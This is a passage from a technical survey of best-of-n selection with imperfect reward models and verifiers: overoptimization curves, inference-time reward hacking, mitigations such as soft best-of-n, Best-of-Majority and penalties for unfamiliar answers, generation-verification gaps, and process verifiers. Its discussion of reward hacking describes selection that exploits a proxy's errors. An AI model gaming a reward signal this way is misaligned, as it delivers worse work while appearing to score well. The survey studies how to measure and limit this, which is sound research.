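where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and so four times the divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, those two points are far apart. If the peak is at n = 25, the gain doesn't disappear until n is about 23,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well.

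Larger reward models had a smaller b, and selection with them reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

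Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping, and selection at large n then favors very long answers.

### How much more data helps

They found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the KL divergence, they prove that

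gain in quality ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. In this model the data contain no information about any other answer, so selection can't be expected to do better than the best of those 2pM. The best of m normally distributed draws is roughly √(2·log m) standard deviations above average, which explains the form of the limit.

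Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further selection can't raise the limit. For best-of-n, K reaches this threshold when n is about 2.7 times the number of relevant answers in the training data. This number is only a rough guide, because real reward models also generalise to answers they haven't seen.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and measured best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy reached rose in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but √M explained only 80%.

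### Whether decline is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues define *inference-time reward hacking* for any selection method with a setting, such as n, that raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence when increased. Reward hacking occurs if there is a value of the setting above which true quality is always lower than at that value. They call the largest such value the *hacking threshold*.

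They titled their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't make decline certain. Its conclusion is that, as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem has two main assumptions. True quality must be bounded, and a larger n must favour higher-scoring answers in a regular way, which best-of-n does when no two scores tie. Four outcomes are then possible, depending on how true quality changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the ranking:

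| Outcome | Among the lowest scores, quality | Among the highest scores, quality | As n grows, selected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises with score | rises with score | keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | rises with score | falls with score | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | falls with score | rises with score | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls with score | falls with score | falls from the start |

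These assumptions don't guarantee the conclusion. Suppose an answer is correct if its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 1,000, so accuracy rises, falls and rises again. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Without that condition, a developer who sees accuracy fall can't be sure that it will keep falling as n grows.

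### Why one setting can't do both jobs

The worst case for best-of-n depends on n as well as on the reward model's error and how rare good answers are. Let e² be the reward model's mean squared error over the policy's answers, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error over the selected answers is at most n·e², and their average error is at most √n·e.

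Huang and colleagues use this reasoning to derive an upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of the ideal, which is the sum of two terms. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. If answers are either right or wrong, it shrinks roughly like exp(−n·p), where p is the policy's success rate. The second term is proportional to √n·e, so it grows with n.

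In the example of the rare bad answer, e² is only about 0.001 if the reward model gives that answer the top score and scores the others accurately. Ignoring constants, the second term is 0.1 at n = 10, 0.32 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 1,000. The actual loss from the bad answer is lower, at 0.01, 0.095 and 0.63 respectively. But Huang and colleagues also proved that for any n above a small constant, there are cases in which the loss is about as large as the second term, so a low average error doesn't make a large n safe.

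In best-of-n, n must be large enough to find good answers but small enough to avoid the reward model's rare mistakes. When quality is a matter of degree, even the best choice of n can leave a loss of about e^(2/3), while the best possible method reduces it to about e. If e is 0.01, these losses are 0.046 and 0.01, again ignoring constants. When answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

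### How large n must be before accuracy falls

The n at which selection starts to reduce accuracy varies, and the reward model makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues tested four reward models with four policies, all based on language models from 2024 or earlier, on three sets of questions. At n = 8,192, selecting with the weakest reward model, OASST (1.4 billion parameters), gave lower accuracy than a single sample in 9 of 11 combinations of policy and question set. In the worst case, Mistral-7B on competition mathematics, selection reduced accuracy by a fifth. The other three reward models gave higher accuracy than a single sample in all 33 of their combinations, and two of them more than doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same mathematics problems.

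A good result at n = 8,192 doesn't rule out a better one at a smaller n. In some cases, though, Huang and colleagues saw accuracy rise over the whole range. They suggest the answers in those cases resembled the reward model's training data.

Declines can also appear much earlier. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used OASST to select answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. On hard questions from BIG-Bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had seen a decline after about 400 samples.

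Specialised reward models can still be exploited at large n. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) paired a newer policy, Qwen3-4B, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained for mathematics. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, best-of-n accuracy tended to fall as n rose from 100 to 2,000.

### Softer selection

*Soft best-of-n* samples the submission from the n candidates, giving each a probability proportional to exp(λ·score). When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

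Suppose a pool of 1,000 contains one copy of the bad answer, with a score of 1.1, about 500 correct answers with a score of 1 and about 499 ordinary wrong ones with a score of 0. Best-of-n always submits the bad answer. Soft best-of-n with λ = 10 submits it only 0.5% of the time, because about 500 correct answers score almost as high. If the bad answer scores 2 instead, soft best-of-n picks it 98% of the time. Soft best-of-n therefore protects against a bad answer that scores slightly above the correct ones, but not against one that scores far above them.

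In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues made true quality fall as the proxy score rose, but only within the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which sets n for each question to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. The average n can take any value above one, so a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly. Randomizing n doesn't stop the exploitation, and true quality eventually fell in the simulation with this method too.

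The protection comes from choosing the setting well, which Khalaf and colleagues do with an algorithm called *HedgeTune*. In best-of-n, one more sample makes only answers above quantile exp(−1/n) more likely, which at n = 16 means the top 6%. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the true quality gained by making these answers more likely equals the quality lost by making the others less likely. It can tune λ or the Poisson average in the same way.

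HedgeTune requires proxy scores and true scores for a sample of answers, but only once. The true scores can come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every candidate. HedgeTune also relies on quality changing direction only once as n grows. In the counterexample above, the same balance occurs near the peak at n = 3 and near the low point at about n = 45.

Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 800 prompts with 12,600 recorded answers each, using small proxy reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons. Tuning found the peak when true quality rose and then fell. When a proxy consistently favoured worse answers, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

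### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to trust the reward model less when an answer is unusual. Huang and colleagues' method limits how far selection can move from the policy. It sets a cutoff score and accepts each answer above it with a probability proportional to the margin. A second setting controls how cautious the method is, and when that setting is fixed, their guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

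With OASST, the method turned Mistral-7B's 20% loss on competition mathematics into a 10% gain. But with the strongest reward model on GSM8K, it reduced the gain from 64% to 53%. The method needs no labels to run. However, Huang and colleagues reported results for the best level of caution, and a developer would need some graded answers to find it.

In April 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed adjusting each answer's score instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the policy. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. Each cell in the table below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

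| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Hard BIG-Bench questions | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. On the two harder sets, choosing the answer most familiar to the network, without using the reward model, worked best, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems. Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer lacked the required format, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it was unfamiliar to the network.

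To train the network, a developer needs no labels, only prompts, answers sampled from the policy and access to the reward model's internal activations. This rules out reward models that return only scores. Larger networks predicted the activations better but gave lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the activations for unusual answers well.

### Voting before scoring

*Best-of-Majority*, the method of Di and colleagues, groups candidates by final answer and discards any answer that makes up less than a share α of the pool. The reward model then chooses among the remaining answers. This limits the damage from the reward model's errors, because an error on a common answer counts heavily in the mean squared error, e². If the policy gives an answer with probability at least α, the error on that answer can't exceed e/√α. With e² at 0.001 and α at 1.5%, the limit is 0.26, however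 large n is.

On MATH-500 with n = 500, best-of-n scored 83.6%, majority voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α. Most of Best-of-Majority's improvement over best-of-n therefore came from using answer frequency. The best α beat majority voting by one point, or five problems, and Di and colleagues compared the values of α on the test problems themselves. On the AIME problems, Best-of-Majority did better than both other methods from n = 200 onward, and its accuracy didn't decline significantly.

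The method needs labels only to tune α, but it also needs answers that can be grouped, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays or software patches. The filter also removes rare correct answers along with rare mistakes. With α at 0.5% and a large pool, it almost always discards an answer that the policy gives once in 1,000 tries, even if that is the only correct one.

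## Whether checking answers is easier than producing them, and how that changes with scale

All these methods try to get the best results from a verifier that makes mistakes. Many researchers expect verifiers to make fewer mistakes as models improve, because checking an answer seems easier than producing one. If language models are better at checking answers than producing them, and this advantage grows with scale, the limits on how much selection can improve results will keep rising.

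Sudoku is the usual example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to produce. Checking a completed grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes, while filling it in can take a long search, and no known method solves every large sudoku quickly. This difference is a property of the puzzle, though, and a given language model may still be bad at checking grids because it misreads a row or fails to apply a rule.

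*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that checking answers is easier for language models than producing them, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that models are aligned with most people. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them. It concerns the best possible algorithms on ever larger problems, so it does not show that existing models are better at checking answers than at producing them. It could be true even if every existing model could only guess whether a completed sudoku was correct.

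*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave models 288 four-by-four sudokus, then had each model check its own solutions. Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters was right 2.1% of the time, and filtering its solutions by its own verdicts didn't help. The version with 72 billion parameters was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Only the largest models improved meaningfully, although checking a sudoku is in principle easier than solving one for all of them.

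### Measuring the gap

Song and colleagues define the *generation-verification gap* between a policy f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f),

where J is the average quality of the answers. Reweighting multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that depends on g's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For rejection sampling, with answers that are simply right or wrong, the gap is the accuracy of accepted answers minus pass@1. When f and g are the same model, it measures how much the model gains by checking its own work.

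A policy that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one percentage point. To allow for this, the *relative gap* divides the gap on each task by the distance from pass@1 to a perfect score, then averages over tasks. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 92% both give a relative gap of 20%.

Song and colleagues measured both quantities on seven families of base models, which are trained only to predict text. Each model generated 128 answers per problem and graded each answer once. The table gives results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For these results, the model reasoned about each answer before scoring it out of ten, and answers scoring at least 8 passed.

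| Parameters (billions) | Pass@1 | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap grows with model size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The plain gap hardly changes beyond 4 billion parameters.

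This pattern doesn't require larger models to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share T of correct answers and F of wrong ones on a task, Bayes' rule gives

relative gap = p·(T − F) / (T·p + F·(1 − p)),

which rises with p even when T and F stay the same. With T at 90% and F at 50%, a policy with p = 0.2 has a gap of 11 points and a relative gap of 14%. At p = 0.8 the gap is 8 points but the relative gap is 39%. Much of the trend could therefore come from larger models solving more problems.

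Keeping T and F steady may still require better checking, since a larger model that checks itself has to catch a larger model's mistakes. Song and colleagues separated the effects of verifier size and policy size by pairing different models within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew when only the verifier got larger and shrank when only the policy did, so the two effects work against each other when both grow.

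The results also depended on how the models graded. When they gave only the probability that an answer was "Correct", without reasoning first, some medium-sized models did worse than a random pick. Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained up to 4.6 points this way, but most of the smallest models gained little from any method. Song and colleagues also tested three families of chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, and two of them showed no upward trend in the relative gap.

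### Recognising facts and recalling them

The gap nearly disappeared on trivia, where no model gained as much as one percentage point from checking its own answers. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters was right 41% of the time, and its own checking changed this by less than half a point. A model can check a sudoku solution against the rules, but it can check its own trivia answer only against the memory that produced it.

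In *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre did find a gap between recognising facts and recalling them, but it depended on how often the model had seen the facts. They made up 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, but with more training, recall usually caught up. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly, so the gap reopened.

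GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which the web covers to very different degrees. The models could neither recognise nor recall facts with little coverage, could recognise but not recall those with more, and could do both for those with plenty. Giving the models more time to reason didn't meaningfully improve recall. More exposure to a fact therefore first opens a gap between recognising and recalling it, then closes that gap, so the advantage of checking facts over producing them can't keep growing with training.

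For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score half the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If those rates held for its own answers, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%, which seems to contradict the result on trivia. But the wrong scores in this test came from the researchers, whereas wrong answers in best-of-n come from the policy itself, so the model already rates them as likely. Another of the researchers' tests suggests that this difference matters, because models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same music chart position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

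### Self-checking and checking by other models

In most of Song and colleagues' experiments, models checked their own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with checking by other models. It tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Two are sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AIME), and four test scientific, social or everyday knowledge. The other three are artificial tasks: sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

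Their main measure is

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct and solver accuracy is pass@1. It is the generation-verification gap for rejection sampling with no limit on the number of draws. To test it, Lu and colleagues ran rejection sampling with all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The formula's predictions correlated with the actual gains, and did so more closely with ten attempts than with three.

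The predicted gains can be the wrong size even when the correlation is good. The formula calculates precision over a whole benchmark, so it can overstate the gain when tasks differ in difficulty, just as the ceiling formula does when applied to averages.

By this measure, models gained least from checking their own answers, and those that solved more problems didn't gain more from it. They gained slightly more when another model from the same family checked their answers, and most when the checker came from a different family. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

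Further training on reasoning strengthened this pattern. It improved Qwen2.5's problem-solving by an average of 8.2% and Qwen3's by 35.4%. Both families then accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking, but became more useful for checking other families' answers. One reason may be that such models already check themselves while solving, so a second check may find little that the first one missed. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

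The other explanation is that similar models make similar mistakes. The more closely two models' solutions resembled each other, as measured by a text-comparison model, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. A verifier that makes the same mistakes as the policy will approve the wrong answers those mistakes produce.

Checking may help more across families partly because the models being checked are often weaker. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 40% to 75% for a weaker policy, but only from 80% to about 95% for a stronger one. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong policy, whereas the models it checks from other families include many weak ones. Even its higher acceptance of its own wrong answers may reflect subtler mistakes rather than familiarity. To settle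 this, one could show a verifier wrong answers to the same problems from itself and from an equally strong model of another family.

Gains were larger on mathematics, sudoku and 3SAT than on factual questions or matrix multiplication. There is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues write that there is none. Multiplying both sides of AB = C by a random column of numbers and comparing the results is much faster for large matrices than multiplying A by B, though this helps a model only if the model does it.

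### Hard problems and convincing mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how checking is affected by the problem, the model answering it and the model checking the answer. Fifteen models checked one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The researchers rated each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

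Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The strength of the policy mattered more for wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger policy. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer.

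These rates strongly affect the ceiling from the ROC analysis. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, and each policy was right half the time on some problem. Selection could then raise accuracy on that problem to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 55% for Qwen3-32B. A better policy is right more often, which raises the ceiling, but its mistakes are harder to catch, which lowers it.

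Models that solve more problems are generally better verifiers, but how much better depends on how hard the problems are. Zhou and colleagues scored verifiers by averaging the share of correct answers they accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, this score rose almost linearly with the verifier's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on other hard problems it barely improved. On easy problems it rose steeply only among verifiers that could solve about 90% of them.

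GPT-4o added little over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier of mathematics in three situations. Both recognised correct answers on easy problems, neither judged the hardest problems well, and both missed most mistakes when strong models produced the answers. In all three, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about ten points, so a developer could save money by using the smaller one but would gain little from either.

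Weak and medium models gained most from selection. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points. Even an imperfect verifier can therefore hide most of the difference in accuracy between two models.

### Larger pools and more verifiers

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) found that the verifier's job got easier as the pool of solutions grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that could pass for right ones. The model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each solution 50 times. The system submitted the solution that passed most often, using direct comparisons to settle near-ties. On 15 AIME problems this gave 8 correct answers, compared with 4 for majority voting and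 1 for a single attempt. On one problem, only one of the 200 solutions had the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, and the highest-scoring wrong answer passed 76%.

To separate this effect from rising coverage, Zhao and colleagues looked only at problems with at least one correct candidate. Accuracy on these still rose with n, which they call *implicit scaling*. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is well justified and so easier to recognise.

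Implicit scaling doesn't require any change in the verifier, but it isn't guaranteed. Judge B in the earlier example gave its highest score mostly to correct answers. When the pool contains a correct answer, Judge B picks a correct one 74% of the time at n = 4, 81% at n = 16 and 86% at n = 64. Judge C, whose highest score went only to a wrong answer, gets worse as the pool grows. Gemini's results suggest that its highest scores were reliable on these problems.

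They were also expensive, at about $650 per AIME problem. Repeating a check averages out random errors, as in Kwok and colleagues' averaged grades, but it doesn't help with a mistake the verifier makes every time. To catch that kind of mistake, a developer needs verifiers that make different mistakes.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues combined 33 reward models and judges in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 candidate answers per question. On average over four benchmarks, pass@1 was 68.4%, majority voting scored 72.2%, Weaver 87.7% and a perfect verifier 91.9%. Weaver closed 82% of the gap between pass@1 and the perfect verifier. A plain average of ten leading reward models scored only 69.1%, so the weight given to each verifier matters.

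Weaver works out the weights mostly without labelled answers. If two verifiers make independent errors, the chance that both accept a random candidate is

p·T₁·T₂ + (1 − p)·F₁·F₂.

Weaver measures how often each pair of verifiers agrees and estimates p from a small labelled sample. It then finds the values of T and F for each verifier that best fit these agreement rates. In one refinement, Weaver also sorts questions by their share of correct candidates, which a developer wouldn't know for new questions.

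Combining verifiers helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose ten verifiers each accept correct answers twice as often as wrong ones, and all ten accept an answer. If their errors are independent, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of 1,024, but if they all make the same errors, the odds only double. In Weaver, using several verifiers improved accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best single one, but each added verifier helped less than the one before. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

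Weaver's success doesn't show that Llama 3.3 70B can check answers to problems it can't solve, because some of the verifiers were larger than Llama and the reward models had been trained on other data. In the same comparison, a method based on self-verification did no better than a single sample.

### Checking an answer or solving the problem again

A verifier can judge an answer without examining it, by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. Suppose it finds the right answer with probability q. When both it and the policy are wrong, let c be the probability that they give the same wrong answer. The verifier then accepts correct answers at a rate of T = q and wrong ones at a rate of F = (1 − q)·c. For a policy with p = 0.3, this gives:

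| Verifier's own success rate (q) | Chance of the same wrong answer (c) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 60% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 94% |

In the top row, accuracy more than doubles even though the verifier is no better at the task than the policy. But asking the policy twice and keeping only answers that agree would do just as well, so this kind of selection is a form of majority voting. In the middle row, the two models share so many mistakes that using the verifier lowers accuracy. In the bottom row, the verifier would have been right 80% of the time by itself, so most of the gain comes from ability that the policy lacks.

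Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to write their own solution for comparison. On hard problems, when a verifier wrongly rejected a correct answer, its own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time. They also cite Krumdick and colleagues, who found that a judge's performance depends heavily on whether it can answer the question itself.

A verifier that solves the problem again also saves no computation. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared two trained verifiers on problems from AIME 2025. Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter *generative* verifier, reasons at length before giving a verdict. Checking 32 solutions once with Heimdall took about 1.5 times as much computation as writing them. The other, a 1.5-billion-parameter *discriminative* verifier, reads a solution and directly outputs a score. It added only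 2% to the computation needed to write the solutions.

At n = 32, pass@1 was 51.9%, best-of-n with the small verifier scored 60.8% and majority voting 66.6%. Combining the small verifier's scores with the frequency of each answer gave 69.1%. When both methods used the same total computation, this combination was more accurate than Heimdall with two checks per solution, up to the computation needed to write about 35 solutions. Beyond that, extra candidates added less, and Heimdall's more careful checks gave higher accuracy.

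The small verifier is very unlikely to be solving competition problems itself, because it writes nothing before giving its score. The 9 points it added to pass@1 are therefore some evidence that it can judge solutions without re-solving the problems. But Montgomery and colleagues trained it on solutions by ten models, labelled right or wrong, so it also brought in information from outside the policy. It may have learned what correct solutions tend to look like rather than how to check their logic.

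Zhao and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper and mostly weaker model, to check Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions. On a set of 140 reasoning puzzles, this gave 84 correct answers, compared with 63 for a single attempt by Pro. But Flash also got 84 right by majority vote over its own solutions, so the whole gain could come from Flash solving the puzzles again rather than checking Pro's work. On 15 AIME problems, Flash's checking gave 7 correct answers, compared with 4 for a majority vote over Pro's solutions and 3 for a majority vote over Flash's. This looks more like real checking, although 15 problems is a very small sample.

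A more direct test is to give the verifier solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which it would accept if it only compared answers. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o rejected 22% of such solutions, about as many as random guessing would, while o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, rejected 80%. The test was probably too small to give precise rates, but it suggests that some models examine the reasoning.

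None of these studies fully separates checking from re-solving. To do so, researchers could pair a policy with a verifier of equal strength and measure how often the verifier solves each problem unaided. They would then keep only the problems it almost never solves, and mix correct solutions, written by people or found in very large samples, with wrong ones. A verifier that relies on re-solving would accept hardly any of the correct solutions. The researchers could also show the verifier only the final answers, and if it did equally well, it wasn't checking the reasoning.

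To measure the gain from checking, researchers would also need to use the computation that the verifier would have used to generate more solutions and take a vote, then subtract the resulting accuracy from the accuracy with selection. Repeating this with larger and larger pairs of equally strong models would show whether checking improves faster than solving.

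## Whether checking each step helps

Developers use the step scores from a process verifier either to rerank, choosing which of n complete solutions to submit, or to search, choosing which unfinished solutions the policy continues.

### Where the step labels come from

Training a process verifier requires solutions with a label on every step, which people supplied at first. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared step labels with final-answer labels on GSM8K. Training on final answers alone gave about as many right answers, but more of them came from solutions with faulty steps. Among solutions with a right answer, 14.0% had a faulty step under the best earlier method and 3.4% under the DeepMind team's method.

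Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. For labelling, the researchers favoured wrong solutions that their current verifier rated highly, so the labels covered the kind of mistake that selecting by verifier score lets through. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Choosing the solution that the process verifier rated highest gave the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting. The models are long out of date, but researchers still train on the labels, known as PRM800K.

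Human labels are expensive, so many later verifiers use labels estimated from sampled continuations. For example, the policy might finish a solution eight times from its third step and get the right answer five times. The third step's label is then 5/8, or simply "correct" because at least one continuation succeeded. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, save computation with a binary search for the first mistake. If continuations from the middle of the solution still succeed, the mistake must come later. Each test halves the steps left to search, so a 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of sixteen.

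These labels depend on the policy as well as on the step. If a step is correct but the rest of the problem is so hard that the policy finishes it only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step is labeled wrong. If a step contains a mistake that the policy corrects 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one continuation succeeds and the step is labeled right.

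*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that verifiers trained on such estimates did worse than those trained on labels from people or from a judge model. To address this, it kept only the labels on which the continuations and a judge agreed. Chen, Wang and colleagues similarly keep a step only if several models locate the mistake in the same place. With 400,000 training examples from each source, filtered labels produced a better verifier than either PRM800K or a set of estimated labels. Filtering reduces the noise, but *R-PRM* (2025) still describes the quality and quantity of step labels as an unsolved problem.

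*The Lessons* also criticises best-of-n accuracy as a test of process verifiers. Policies often reach the right answer through flawed steps, and best-of-n counts these solutions as successes. A verifier that correctly gives them low scores can therefore have lower best-of-n accuracy than one that doesn't. Many existing verifiers tended to give their lowest step score to the final answer, which suggests that they were assessing the answer more than the reasoning.

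### From step scores to one score

To rerank finished solutions, the developer has to turn each solution's step scores into a single number. The choice can change the winner:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 on each of six steps | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The product selects B, the minimum selects C and the last step selects A. The product makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, though it penalizes long solutions. The minimum rates a solution by its worst step. The last score is the natural choice if the scores estimate the chance of ending at the right answer, because it takes the whole solution into account.

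Whether a solution is ranked by its last step's score, its minimum step score or the product of its step scores may matter little. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter policy and a process verifier of the same size on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 scored 72.7% with the last step, 72.2% with the minimum and 72.0% with the product, differences that were not statistically significant. Two other rules did clearly worse. Summing the step scores, which favours long solutions, gave 67.6%, and taking the highest, which ignores every mistake, gave 68.8%.

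### How beam search can lose the only good path

A wrong score does more damage in a search than in reranking. Suppose someone drains a third of a full 240-litre tank, then a quarter of what remains. That leaves 120 litres.

Suppose a beam search keeps two unfinished solutions at a time, and the policy writes two continuations of each. After the first step, the search has kept "160 litres remain", with a score of 0.8, and "a third plus a quarter is seven twelfths", with a score of 0.7. Adding the fractions is a mistake, because the quarter applies only to the remainder. The policy then writes four second steps:

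| First step | Second step | Score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 litres remain | A quarter of 160 is 40 | 0.70 | 120 |
| 160 litres remain | A quarter of 240 is 60 | 0.75 | 100 |
| Seven twelfths drained | Seven twelfths of 240 is 140 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Seven twelfths drained | Seven twelfths of 240 is 130 | 0.20 | 110 |

The score of 0.90 is inflated because the multiplication, though correct, carries out a wrong plan. If the verifier had given that step 0.50, the search would have kept both continuations of the correct first step. Instead it keeps the steps that scored 0.90 and 0.75, and discards the only path to 120. In the third step, both remaining solutions subtract and arrive at 100. The verifier can no longer recover the right answer, and the agreement between the two solutions makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

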